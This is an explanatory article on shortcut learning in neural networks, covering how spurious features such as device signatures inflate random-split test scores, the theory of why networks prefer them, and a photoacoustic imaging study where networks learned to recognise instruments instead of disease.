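# Shortcut learning from spurious features, and how tests on held-out days and environments expose it

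## What is a shortcut, and what does a test score claim?

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine learning model gives right answers on the data at hand for a reason that has little to do with its task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) recounts a case from radiology in which a neural network detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan, and to predict pneumonia from the share of that hospital's patients who had it.

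Data from instruments generally carry this risk. Scanners, microphones and radio receivers leave traces in what they record, and so do the conditions on the day of recording. The usual test of a network doesn't show whether it relies on these traces, because the test data contain them too. Tests on data from other days, devices or places can partly show this.

A classifier is a function that assigns an input, such as an image or a stretch of sound, to one of several classes. A neural network is a function of this kind with a great many adjustable numbers. To train it, an engineer collects samples together with their right answers, the labels, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers step by step until the errors are small. The size of the error on one sample is the loss, ℓ. Ordinary training minimises its average over all n training samples,

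(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f is the network, xᵢ an input and yᵢ its label. The name for this is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The formula contains inputs and labels and nothing about why a given input has its label, so any rule that gets the labels right will do.

A large network can memorise its training samples, so a small training loss is weak evidence that it will classify new samples correctly. The engineer therefore holds some samples back as a test set and measures the fraction that the trained network classifies correctly. This fraction, the accuracy, estimates how often the network would be right on new samples from the same source as the test data. For n independent test samples and an accuracy p, the standard error of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n), so a score of 95% on 200 samples has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. The standard error accounts only for the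 chance variation in which samples were drawn. The network's accuracy on data from a different source may differ from the test score by much more than this, and testing on more samples from the original source would not reveal the difference.

### Two pumps, two sensors, two days

Suppose a factory wants to tell worn pumps from intact ones by their vibration. On Monday an engineer tapes sensor A to an intact pump and cuts the recording into 500 clips of one second. On Tuesday she tapes sensor B to a worn pump and gets 500 more. The worn pump's bearing rattles at a certain pitch. Sensor B has a faint electrical hum, which sensor A lacks.

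The rattle is a core feature, a property of the input that is informative about the label wherever the model is meant to work. The hum is a spurious feature, a property that correlates with the label in the collected data but not reliably elsewhere. If the network separates the classes by the hum, it has learned a shortcut, a decision rule that relies on a spurious feature and so passes the usual test but fails when the correlation changes. The hum is also a device signature, the measurable trace that one physical instrument or transmitter leaves in its data through noise, faults or manufacturing variation.

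A nuisance variable is anything that changes the input without changing the right answer, such as the temperature of the hall, the exact spot under the tape, or the choice of sensor. Every dataset has many of them, and most do no great harm. A temperature that drifts up and down during both recordings makes the rattle harder to detect, but a model can't use it in place of the rattle to predict the label. A nuisance variable produces a spurious feature when something ties it to the label, as the engineer's schedule did here. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those that arise in sampling. Waterbirds tend to have water behind them in the world, but a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures is an accident of collection, as is the hum of sensor B.

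An environment is a set of data collected under one set of conditions, such as one day, device, site, person or session. The pump data contain two environments, Monday with sensor A and Tuesday with sensor B. Each contains only one class, so no analysis of these 1,000 clips can establish whether "worn" means the rattle, the hum or Tuesday.

One way to divide such data into a training and a test set is a random split, which assigns each sample by chance, regardless of its origin. The engineer might shuffle her clips and use 800 for training and 200 for testing. Both sets would then contain clips from both sensors, with the hum in every clip of the worn pump.

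A grouped split puts all samples from one recording, device, person or site in either the training set or the test set. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, cite a study of tissue images that used the same patients for training and testing, although its claim was about new patients. A split grouped by patient prevents this mistake. In a temporal split, the test data come from different days than the training data, usually later ones.

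Neither a grouped nor a temporal split works on the existing pump data, because holding out sensor B, or Tuesday, would leave no worn pumps in the training set. The engineer has to record more data, and doing so on a later date is not enough. If she again puts sensor A on the intact pump and B on the worn one, the hum will distinguish the pumps as well as before. She needs the missing pairings, with A on a worn pump and B on an intact one. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) applies this principle to models that turn camera images and a language instruction into actions. One set of tests keeps the combinations of visual cue and task from training, and another pairs the cues with different tasks. The paper also counts how often a model carries out the task that goes with the cue instead of the one in the instruction, which separates reliance on the cue from other failures.

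In an example with invented numbers, one network uses only the hum, and another uses the rattle and gets 90% of clips right on either sensor.

| Rule | Random split | Crossed pairs only (intact on B, worn on A) | Both pumps on both sensors, another day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hum | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Rattle | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The inflation gap is the score under a random split minus the score under a split that keeps environments apart. If we take the last column as the second score, the gap is 50 points for the hum rule and zero for the rattle rule. An engineer who had only the random-split scores would choose the hum rule.

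### The definition by test data

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that scores highly on independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) test data but fails on out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) test data. I.i.d. test samples come from the same distribution as the training samples, which in practice means that somebody split one collection at random. O.o.d. test data differ systematically from the training data. Only some of all possible decision rules fit the training data, and those that fit it but fail on i.i.d. test data are overfitted. Among the rules that pass the i.i.d. test, shortcuts fail on o.o.d. data, while the intended solution still works.

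A toy experiment by Geirhos and colleagues shows that an i.i.d. test can't reveal which rule a network has learned. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than chance when position no longer went with shape. At least three rules fit the original pictures: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. If the test pictures had random sizes, the pixel-count rule would fail, but the position rule would still work as long as the positions stayed the same. A test on other data can therefore expose a shortcut only if it breaks the correlation the shortcut relies on. The pictures also don't determine which rule is right. People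 expect the network to use shape, but Geirhos and colleagues grant that this depends on the observer.

Shortcut learning is sometimes named after Clever Hans, a horse that answered sums in public in early twentieth-century Germany by tapping a hoof. Pfungst reports in *Clever Hans* that the horse was right in 89% of tests when it could see the questioner and in 6% when large blinders blocked its view. It began to tap when the questioner bent forward and stopped when he gave a slight, involuntary jerk of his head. As long as the horse could see a questioner who knew the answer, no number of further sums could have shown whether it was doing arithmetic or watching the questioner.

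Stricter definitions do not quite agree. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part must carry information about the label that the core part lacks; in use, it must carry none. This definition fits the pumps if the rattle is sometimes too faint to hear. But if the rattle identifies every worn pump without error, the hum can add no information about the label, so it does not count as spurious even if the network relies on it. Yet *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) includes perfectly informative core features alongside less reliable spurious ones among the standard cases to study. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no unified formal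 definition. The looser definition used for the pumps, a property that goes with the label in the collected data but not reliably elsewhere, covers both situations.

### Leakage, shortcuts and drift

When a model does worse in use than it did on the test, people blame leakage, a shortcut or drift, often without telling them apart. The three have different remedies, and any of them can occur alone. Leakage is a fault of the evaluation, in which training or evaluation includes information that would not be available in use, making the test score too high. A shortcut is a property of the rule the network has learned. Drift is a real change over time in the inputs, the labels or the relation between them.

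Leakage can inflate a test score even when the network has learned a good rule. In this case, the engineer records both pumps with both sensors on both days, so the hum is unrelated to wear. She then uses all her clips, including the ones she will later test on, to find the frequency bands that best separate the classes. The bands lie around the rattle, and the rule is good. She reports 94%, but next week's clips give 90%. She doesn't need to fix the network, but she does need to choose the bands from the training clips alone and test again.

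A shortcut can occur without leakage. Suppose the factory has for years fitted sensor B to its old pumps and sensor A to its new ones, and nearly all the worn pumps are old. The engineer draws a fair sample of the factory's pumps and tests on pumps that did not appear in training. Her score is correct for the factory's current pumps and sensors. But the network relies on the hum, and nobody notices until a fitter puts sensor B on a new pump.

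Drift can occur even when the test was careful and the network learned a good rule. Suppose the network relies on the rattle and was evaluated properly, but six months later the factory tightens its wear limit, so a pump with a faint rattle now counts as worn. The same clip now has a different correct label. *CaDrift* (2026) describes this as a change in P(y|X), the probability of a label given the input, and contrasts it with covariate shift, in which only the distribution of the inputs, P(X), changes. Thicker oil in winter, which dulls the sound of every pump, would be a covariate shift if each clip kept its correct label. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) covers both with one definition, under which drift occurs when the data depend statistically on time. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) is stricter and requires the change to be unforeseeable, which would seem to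 exclude the winter change. Because a random split mixes the days, it can miss drift entirely, as *A Comprehensive Review of Machine Learning Advances on Data Change* (2024) notes.

Kapoor and Narayanan, whose survey of 17 scientific fields found errors affecting 329 papers, use "leakage" more broadly. Their definition includes any spurious relationship that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data, and one branch of their taxonomy covers every test set that does not come from the population the claim is about. They place a pneumonia model that failed on another hospital's images in that branch, under sampling bias, whereas Geirhos and colleagues treat a similar case as a shortcut. Under the broad definition, the original pump recordings would also count as leakage. The narrower definition lets us examine the score and the learned rule separately.

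### The two roles of a device signature

Whether a feature is core or spurious depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that if the aim were to sort its birds by habitat, the background would be relevant and their appearance would be spurious. Likewise, if the engineer had wanted to know which sensor recorded a pump clip, the hum would be the core feature and the rattle the shortcut.

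Radio fingerprinting aims to recognise a transmitter by its hardware, whatever message it sends. Small manufacturing faults in filters, oscillators and clocks make every transmitter's signal deviate slightly from the ideal, for example by shifting its carrier frequency off the nominal value, as *An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* (2025) explains. The network should learn this device signature. But *TrustAgent-RFF* (2026) lists other factors that shape the received wave, including the receiver, the channel (the path of the wave through its surroundings), the distance, the time of collection and the environment. If each transmitter was recorded in its own session, the network can learn to recognise the session instead. The receiver also adds its own distortions, so every recording contains a second device signature that the network should ignore.

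In medical imaging and most other sensing, the label describes the patient or object, and the instrument's signature is unwanted. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) studied photoacoustic imaging, which sends laser pulses into tissue and detects the ultrasound that comes back. Even after they had corrected the visible artefacts in images from four instruments of the same model, a network could identify which instrument had made a patient's image, with an AUROC of 1.0 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

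They then trained networks to detect peripheral artery disease and varied how strongly the disease correlated with which of two instruments was used. A network trained on data with a moderate correlation did well on test data where the correlation was as strong or stronger, but did steadily worse as the correlation weakened or reversed. The performance of a network trained on uncorrelated data stayed the same throughout. When one instrument was used only for sick people in the training data and the other only for healthy people, as with the pump schedule, the predictions depended only on the instrument.

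## Why does a network take the shortcut when a real feature is available?

Sometimes the shortcut improves the predictions, as when the worn pump's rattle is too faint to hear in some clips. Shortcut learning is harder to explain when the core feature determines the label completely. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, give the example of classifying hair colour in photographs of celebrities. A network could reach zero loss using only the hair, but in practice networks also rely on cues that predict the label less reliably.

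### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes how well a feature predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it. Predictivity is the share of samples in which the feature points to the right label, P(y = sign(z)), where z is the feature's value and y is the label, +1 or −1. Availability covers whatever makes a network more likely to use a feature than its predictivity would justify. A hum and a rattle may predict wear equally well, but a hum five times as loud as the rattle is more available.

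To vary predictivity and availability separately, Hermann and colleagues generated artificial data from pairs of numbers, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut, and embedded both in 100-dimensional inputs. They made the shortcut more available by multiplying it by a constant. Even a statistically optimal classifier uses a correlated shortcut to some extent, so they measured how much more each trained network relied on it than the optimal classifier would. When both features had a predictivity of 90%, the networks relied too much on the amplified shortcut. When the shortcut was multiplied by 64, they did so even if its predictivity was only 85%. The excess grew with the depth of the network and was larger in nonlinear networks than in linear ones, which had almost none.

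A feature's size in the image had a similar effect. ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied too heavily on the larger of two coloured shapes, even when the smaller one predicted the label better. Hermann and colleagues also tested the network on Waterbirds, a benchmark of birds on land and water backgrounds. When they removed patches of the background or its colour, the network's accuracy on birds with the wrong background rose.

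The two properties are hard to separate outside such experiments. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) says that availability is hard to define mathematically in a unique way. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that the measured availability of a shortcut rose as the shortcut became more correlated with the label.

### Two features, two weights

The simplest example in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) has two numbers per sample and shows how both properties affect training. Let y be +1 for a worn pump and −1 for an intact one. The core feature, the rattle, equals y. The spurious feature, the hum, equals 5y in 95% of the training samples and −5y in the other 5%, the reversed samples.

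A linear classifier computes w₁ · rattle + w₂ · hum and predicts the sign of the result. Multiplying this by y gives the margin m, which is positive when the prediction is right. The margin is w₁ + 5w₂ for an ordinary sample and w₁ − 5w₂ for a reversed one, so the classifier gets the reversed samples right only if w₁ is more than five times w₂. The weights (1, 0) classify every sample correctly.

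Training starts from (0, 0) and reduces the logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which is the cross-entropy loss for two classes. In each gradient step a sample pushes the weights in the direction y · (rattle, hum), with a force of 1/(1 + eᵐ). At the start every margin is zero and every sample pushes with a force of ½. The first step therefore points along the average direction:

0.95 · (1, 5) + 0.05 · (1, −5) = (1, 4.5).

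A reversed sample now has a margin proportional to 1 − 5 × 4.5 = −21.5. The classifier is right on 95% of the samples and wrong on every reversed one, as if it used the hum alone. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that in very wide networks, the spurious part grows faster at first if βₛ(2α − 1) > β꜀. This condition has the same form as 5 × 0.9 > 1 in the example.

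After that, the margins of the ordinary samples grow and their force shrinks. At a margin of 3, an ordinary sample pushes with a force of only 0.05, while the reversed samples, still wrong, push with nearly full force. The two groups push the hum's weight w₂ in opposite directions, and it stops growing when 5w₂ reaches about ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.9. Both groups push the rattle's weight w₁ up, so it keeps rising. With small steps, the classifier takes about 25 units of training time to get the reversed samples right, where training time is the number of steps times the learning rate (the factor that scales each step).

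*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proved that if some choice of weights classifies every training sample correctly, gradient descent on a linear classifier approaches the direction of the maximum-margin solution. This is the shortest weight vector that gives every sample a margin of at least 1. The example requires w₁ + 5w₂ ≥ 1 and w₁ − 5w₂ ≥ 1. Adding the two gives w₁ ≥ 1, so the shortest solution is (1, 0), which gives the hum no weight.

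The approach is very slow because the forces weaken as the margins grow. In the example, w₁ grows like the logarithm of the training time, while w₂ settles near 0.29. The hum still contributes a fifth as much as the rattle after about 3,600 units of training, and a tenth as much after about 5.7 million. This causes no errors as long as the hum keeps its strength, but after 3,600 units, a reversed hum more than five times as loud would again produce errors.

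Nagarajan and colleagues call this effect a statistical skew. They proved that the relative contribution of the spurious feature falls only as 1/ln t, where t is the training time, and that it falls more slowly when the correlation is stronger. To look for the effect in neural networks, they took two copies of a set of images and added a spurious feature that agreed with the label in one copy and contradicted it in the other. They then duplicated the agreeing copy until it was ten times as large as the other. Duplicates leave the maximum-margin solution unchanged, but a fully connected network trained on digits and a ResNet trained on small photographs both relied more on the spurious feature than networks trained on the balanced set.

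Suppose no training sample is reversed, as when each class is recorded on its own device. Only the condition w₁ + 5w₂ ≥ 1 remains, and the shortest solution is (1, 5)/26. Its length is about 0.2, while a solution that uses only the rattle has length 1. The margin on a reversed sample is (1 − 25)/26 ≈ −0.92. Every gradient step points along (1, 5), so the classifier stays wrong on reversed samples however long training runs. The photoacoustic experiment that used one instrument for the sick and another for the healthy is a measured example of this.

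| Reversed samples in training | Direction of first step | Training time until they come right | Maximum-margin solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | (1, 4.5) | about 25 | (1, 0) |
| 0.1% | (1, 4.99) | about 2,000 | (1, 0) |
| None | (1, 5) | never | (1, 5)/26 |

A few counterexamples change what the classifier can learn, and their share of the training data determines how soon it learns it. So the clips with swapped sensors that the engineer needs for her test would also help in training.

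The linear networks in Hermann and colleagues' study hardly favoured the amplified feature. Their result differs from the example because the classes in their data overlap. No weights classify every sample correctly, so the loss has a minimum at finite weights, and making a feature five times as large makes its best weight one fifth as large. In separable data, the loss keeps falling as the weights grow, and the scale of the features influences the direction of that growth.

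### Gradient starvation

Shrinking gradients also affect learning in nonlinear networks. Once a network classifies a sample confidently using one feature, that sample contributes little to learning any other. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) named this gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* and described how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones.

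*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) defines one feature as starving another if strengthening the first lowers the network's response to the second at the end of training. The paper proves that this happens with cross-entropy loss when the same samples contain two features of unequal strength. The proof uses the neural tangent kernel (NTK), an approximation that treats a very wide network as linear in its parameters, so it doesn't cover networks whose internal features change much during training.

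Their simplest experiment used a nonlinear network with 500 hidden units and two classes of points in a plane. When a straight line could barely separate the classes, the network learned a nearly straight boundary and used only the horizontal position. After a slight shift of the points, no straight line could separate them, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and vertical positions. Longer training, dropout and a different optimiser did not produce the curved boundary on the separable data. As in the linear example, a few points that the easy rule could not classify changed what the network learned.

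The evidence from real images is more mixed. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network on Colored MNIST, in which a handwritten digit's colour is correlated with its label. Its accuracy was 91.1% in training and 23.7% on a test set where most digits had the opposite colour. But a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so shape predicts the label only 75% of the time, while colour predicts it 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the training environment. A classifier therefore has to use colour to maximise training accuracy. The celebrity photographs are a better test because the hair colour the network has to predict is visible. A network trained on them reached 94.6% accuracy on average but only 40.4% on its worst group, blond men, who made up 0.85% of the training pictures.

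In the two-feature example a single counterexample would eventually have been enough. Here there were 1,387 of them.

### Counterexamples that the network memorises

The example has only two features, so the rattle is the only way to get a reversed sample right. Real inputs have thousands of dimensions, so a network can instead fit a few such samples by memorizing the noise in each one.

Puli and colleagues added such noise to the two-feature example. Each input had 300 dimensions: a shortcut of size 10 that agreed with the label in 90% of the samples, a core feature that always equalled the label, and 298 dimensions of random noise. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 samples and tested it on data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. Even after 50,000 passes through the training data, it classified every training sample correctly but fewer than 40% of the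 test samples. On new samples where the shortcut disagreed with the label, it was right about 30% of the time.

In this setting the maximum-margin solution itself relies on the shortcut. A weight of 0.1 on a shortcut of size 10 gives the ordinary samples a margin of 1, whereas the core feature would need a weight of 1. The classifier can use noise to correct the reversed samples. If it adds up their noise vectors, each multiplied by its sample's label, and uses the sum as weights, the margins of those samples grow in proportion to the number of dimensions d. The margins of all other samples change only by random amounts of order √d. In high dimensions, the classifier can therefore memorise the reversed samples with small weights and little effect on the rest.

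Their theorem gives the conditions for this. The reversed samples must make up less than a tenth of the training set and be few relative to d, and the shortcut must be large enough. The classifier may have fewer parameters than training samples, as it did in the experiment, so an oversized model isn't necessary. This qualifies the lesson of the two-feature example, because counterexamples help only if they are too many or too varied for the classifier to absorb as noise.

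Nagarajan and colleagues found a related cause, which they call geometric skew, in real images. Using MNIST digits, they measured the length of the shortest weight vector that classifies a given number of samples by their core features. This length grew with the number of samples, possibly because larger sets contain more difficult ones. A classifier can therefore keep its weight vector shorter by using the spurious feature for the large majority of samples and the core features only for the few reversed ones.

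They proved a bound for a class of tasks in which the core features determine the label and the spurious feature is +1 or −1. Let r be the length needed for the reversed samples alone, divided by the length needed for all samples. The maximum-margin classifier then gives the spurious feature a weight of at least 1 − 2√r. For r = 0.01 this is 0.8, so reversing the feature lowers a margin of about 1 by 1.6 and makes the prediction wrong. As r approaches 1, a matching upper bound on the weight approaches zero. In their digit experiment, accuracy on reversed data fell steadily as the correlation in the training data grew.

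A preference for large margins usually helps. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains that it is one reason classifiers do well on new samples from the same source. Puli and Nagarajan show that the same preference can favour a shortcut when the source changes. Puli and colleagues conclude that training should aim for equal margins on all samples, and they derive a remedy from this.

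### Simple features first

In the examples so far, the core feature was as simple as the shortcut, but many real features are more complicated. A network can recognise a constant hum from its average strength at one frequency, but a worn bearing may show up only in how several frequencies change together.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly et al., 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature. A feature that is positive in one class and negative in the other needs one piece, while a feature along which the classes alternate in several bands needs more. The paper proves that when a simple feature and a three-band feature both predict the class perfectly, a trained network with one hidden layer gives nearly all the weight to the simple one.

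Shah and colleagues then built a dataset, MNIST-CIFAR, in which each picture shows a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks learned to classify the pictures perfectly. When the researchers swapped the vehicles at random between pictures, the networks' outputs hardly changed, but when they swapped the digits, accuracy fell to chance. The vehicles were learnable too, since one of the networks reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on them alone.

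Networks sometimes relied on the simple feature even when it was less predictive than the complex ones. In another artificial dataset, the simple feature predicted the label correctly 95% of the time, while several complex features always did. The networks used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on test data, although they reached 100% when Shah and colleagues removed it. This result is stronger than the linear theory would suggest, because the shortcut lowered accuracy even on data from the same source.

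*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyzes this competition mathematically in a nonlinear network during training. Each input consists of d values of +1 or −1. The label follows the XOR rule: it is +1 if the first two values differ and −1 if they are equal. The third value is a spurious feature that usually agrees with the label. Neither of the first two values predicts the label alone, so the initial training steps push the network strongly towards the third value and only very weakly towards the combination of the first two. The spurious part and the XOR part of the network both grow exponentially, but the spurious part has a large head start. Once it classifies most samples confidently, it suppresses the growth of the XOR part.

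They proved that if the share of reversed samples is very small (shrinking faster than 1/log d), the network ends up right on almost all ordinary samples and wrong on almost all reversed ones, even with about enough data to learn XOR if the spurious feature were absent. For a constant share of reversed samples, their evidence is preliminary and resembles the linear example. In simulations with d = 100, some neurons began to learn XOR after about 500 steps, while others kept the spurious feature. In a simplified calculation for one neuron, the spurious contribution levels off at ln((1 − λ)/λ), where λ is the share of reversed samples. For λ = 5%, this is again 2.9.

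### Where the linear picture ends

The linear example starts with two given features, but a deep network has to construct its features from raw input, and there is no general definition of a feature. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier demonstrations of simplicity bias used partly artificial datasets for this reason. The cause of the bias is also unsettled. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, reviews evidence that networks learn differences in class averages before more complex statistics. It suggests that networks may actually be biased towards patterns that are unusually frequent in the data, and that these patterns happen to be simple.

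The accounts are also in tension, because Puli and colleagues blame the preference for large margins, but the networks of Shah and colleagues ended up with small ones. A classifier that used both the digit and the vehicle would have had a larger margin than one that used only the digit. Pezeshki and colleagues suggest that the two accounts can be reconciled because a network can have a large margin in its hidden layers and a small one in the input. We therefore cannot use the maximum-margin solution for the raw data, which is easy to compute in the linear example, to predict what a deep network will learn.

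A network whose output ignores a feature may still carry some trace of it. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) re-examined the MNIST-CIFAR task. It treated the top ranks in a spectral analysis as the most important features and found that networks generally do respond to the vehicles. This need not conflict with the finding of Shah and colleagues, who tested whether the final predictions changed. Training details such as the learning rate also matter. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* observed that, at high learning rates, occasional large updates reset a neuron's growing use of a spurious feature, presumably when the network misclassified reversed samples.

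The amount of data can change the outcome in either direction. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) models a network as choosing the rule that minimizes L + N · D, where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training samples and D is the number of extra bits needed per label because the rule is inaccurate. In an invented example, the hum rule needs 100 bits plus 0.3 per sample, and the rattle rule needs 1,000 bits and nothing per sample. The hum rule has the lower total up to 3,000 samples, and the rattle rule has the lower total beyond that.

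More data can also do harm if the rattle is an imperfect guide and the recordings contain a complicated trace of the environment that improves the predictions. With few samples, the improvement is too small to outweigh the trace's complexity, but with enough samples it does. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on digits that carried both a colour and a watermark drawn from a set of random patterns specific to each environment, and report that the networks changed features in the order the theory predicts. A network that has stopped relying on a simple shortcut may therefore learn to recognise the devices if it is trained on still more recordings from the same few devices.

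## How does a measuring device leave a signature that a network can use?

Like radio transmitters, measuring instruments of the same make and model differ slightly because their parts vary in manufacture and wear at different rates. Bender and colleagues traced such differences from the hardware to a network's predictions, using four photoacoustic instruments of the same model, the MSOT Acuity Echo.

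### From the laser pulse to the image

The laser pulse enters the skin through a membrane. Tissue that absorbs the light heats up slightly and expands, producing ultrasound that an arc of 256 sensors records. Software then reconstructs an image using a method called delay-and-sum. For each point in the image, it calculates how long sound takes to travel from there to each sensor, then adds up what the sensors recorded at those times. The instrument repeats this at several wavelengths because blood absorbs light differently depending on how much oxygen it carries.

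The instruments differed at every stage. To measure some of these differences without a patient, the researchers fixed the probe above a water tank and recorded more than 45,000 frames with three of the four instruments. The energy of the laser pulses varied with wavelength differently in each instrument. The sensors differed in thermal noise, the random fluctuation present even when there is nothing to record. The membranes also produce their own signal, and its strength relative to the noise differed between instruments.

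Other differences appeared in images of people. Four broken sensors in instrument 1, including one near the centre of the arc, left streaks across the image. In instrument 2, every eighth sensor responded slightly too early, so the software placed its signal incorrectly, creating more streaks. Electromagnetic interference, which the study calls complex parasitic noise, added ring-shaped patterns to images from instrument 1. The skin also appeared about 1.6 mm deeper in images from instrument 2. Bender, Knopp and colleagues suggest in the study's *Supplementary* that this was because the space behind the membrane held different amounts of coupling fluid.

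Some of these traces come from manufacturing, and others develop later. Sensors fail, membranes get scratched, and the filling can change, so the same instrument may have a different signature in June than in January.

### What the corrections left behind

The researchers then used calf images of 295 people, 142 healthy volunteers and 153 patients with peripheral artery disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce blood flow to the legs. The images came from one hospital, which had used instruments 1 and 2, so the remaining results concern only those two of the four instruments.

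The researchers made the corrections in five steps. They shifted the signals of the early sensors into line with those of their neighbours. They removed parasitic noise from the outer 64 sensors with a singular value decomposition, which splits a recording into a sum of patterns. They limited this step to those sensors because applying it to all of them also weakened the signal from the tissue. They then averaged eight successive frames, replaced the signal of each broken sensor with an interpolation from its neighbours, and moved each image so that the skin was always at the same depth. The corrections made the streaks and rings much fainter.

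To measure how strongly the images still depended on the instrument, the researchers used the normalised Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (nHSIC). Let X be a matrix with one row of image data per person, and z a column that codes which instrument recorded each person, both with their averages subtracted. Then

nHSIC = ‖zᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖z‖²),

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The value is 0 if the image data have no linear relation to the instrument. It is 1 if the images differ only along a single direction and that direction matches the instrument exactly.

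The corrections lowered the value for the instrument from 0.440 to 0.189, while the value for health status hardly changed, from 0.045 to 0.043. Bender and colleagues infer that the corrections removed little of the disease signal. But the corrected images still depended more than four times as strongly on the instrument as on the person's health.

Yet networks reached the AUROC of 1.0 for recognising the instrument on these corrected images. This is compatible with the lower nHSIC because nHSIC measures how much of the variation between images goes with the instrument, while a classifier needs only one consistent difference, however small. Suppose the images vary along two independent directions, one that matches the instrument perfectly and an unrelated one with five times the variance. The nHSIC is then 1/√(1² + 5²) ≈ 0.2, yet a classifier that uses only the matching direction is always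 right. A large drop in such a measure is therefore weak evidence that a network can no longer use the signature.

The researchers also trained networks on smaller and smaller parts of the image. With all six wavelengths, the AUROC was still 0.98 on squares of tissue 3 mm wide, about 1% of the full area. With a single wavelength, it was 0.89 on 6 mm squares and 0.74 on 3 mm squares. The signature was therefore not confined to the streaks above the skin. No person appeared in both the training and test sets, so the networks could not have succeeded by recognising individuals. The training set also contained 40 people for each combination of instrument and health status, which prevented the networks from using the disease as a clue to the instrument.

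An engineer can run the same kind of test for any nuisance variable she has recorded, by training a network to predict that variable, such as the sensor or the day, instead of the label. High accuracy means a shortcut is possible, but whether a network trained on the real task would use it depends on how the variable relates to the label.

### Varying the correlation between device and disease

The central experiment varied this relation, measured by the phi coefficient, φ, and left the images unchanged. If half the people are sick and each instrument recorded the same number of people, φ is the share of the sick people recorded with instrument 1 minus the share recorded with instrument 2. At φ = −1, all the sick people were recorded with instrument 2 and all the healthy ones with instrument 1. At φ = 1, the pairing is reversed, and at φ = 0, the instrument gives no information about health.

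Each training set contained 96 people, 48 sick and 48 healthy, with 48 from each instrument. At φ = −0.5, 36 of the sick people came from instrument 2 and 12 from instrument 1, and these numbers were reversed for the healthy people. The researchers built training sets for nine values of φ, trained five networks for each value, and averaged the five networks' predictions. Judging by the counts in the study, the correlation in the original data was only about 0.05, so the researchers created the strong correlations by choosing whom to include.

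The test set was always the same 64 people, 16 for each combination of instrument and health. The researchers obtained scores for different values of φ by giving the four groups different weights. If TPR₁ and TPR₂ are the shares of sick people that the network detects on each instrument, the share it would detect in a population with correlation φ is

TPR(φ) = (1 + φ)/2 · TPR₁ + (1 − φ)/2 · TPR₂.

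The table gives some of the AUROC values for disease that Bender and colleagues list in the supplement.

| φ in training | Test φ = −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| −0.25 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| −0.5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| −1 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

In the table, only the networks trained at φ = 0 have nearly the same accuracy at every test value of φ. When tested at φ = 1, the networks trained at φ = −0.5 did worse than chance, and those trained at φ = −1, which relied completely on the instrument, were wrong every time.

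Suppose a hospital tests each set of networks only on people with the same correlation as in those networks' training data, as happens with a random split. The AUROC is then 0.77 for networks trained at a correlation of 0, 0.77 at −0.25, 0.82 at −0.5 and 1.00 at −1. The hospital could not tell the fair networks from the slightly biased ones, and it would prefer the networks trained at −1, which had learned nothing about the disease.

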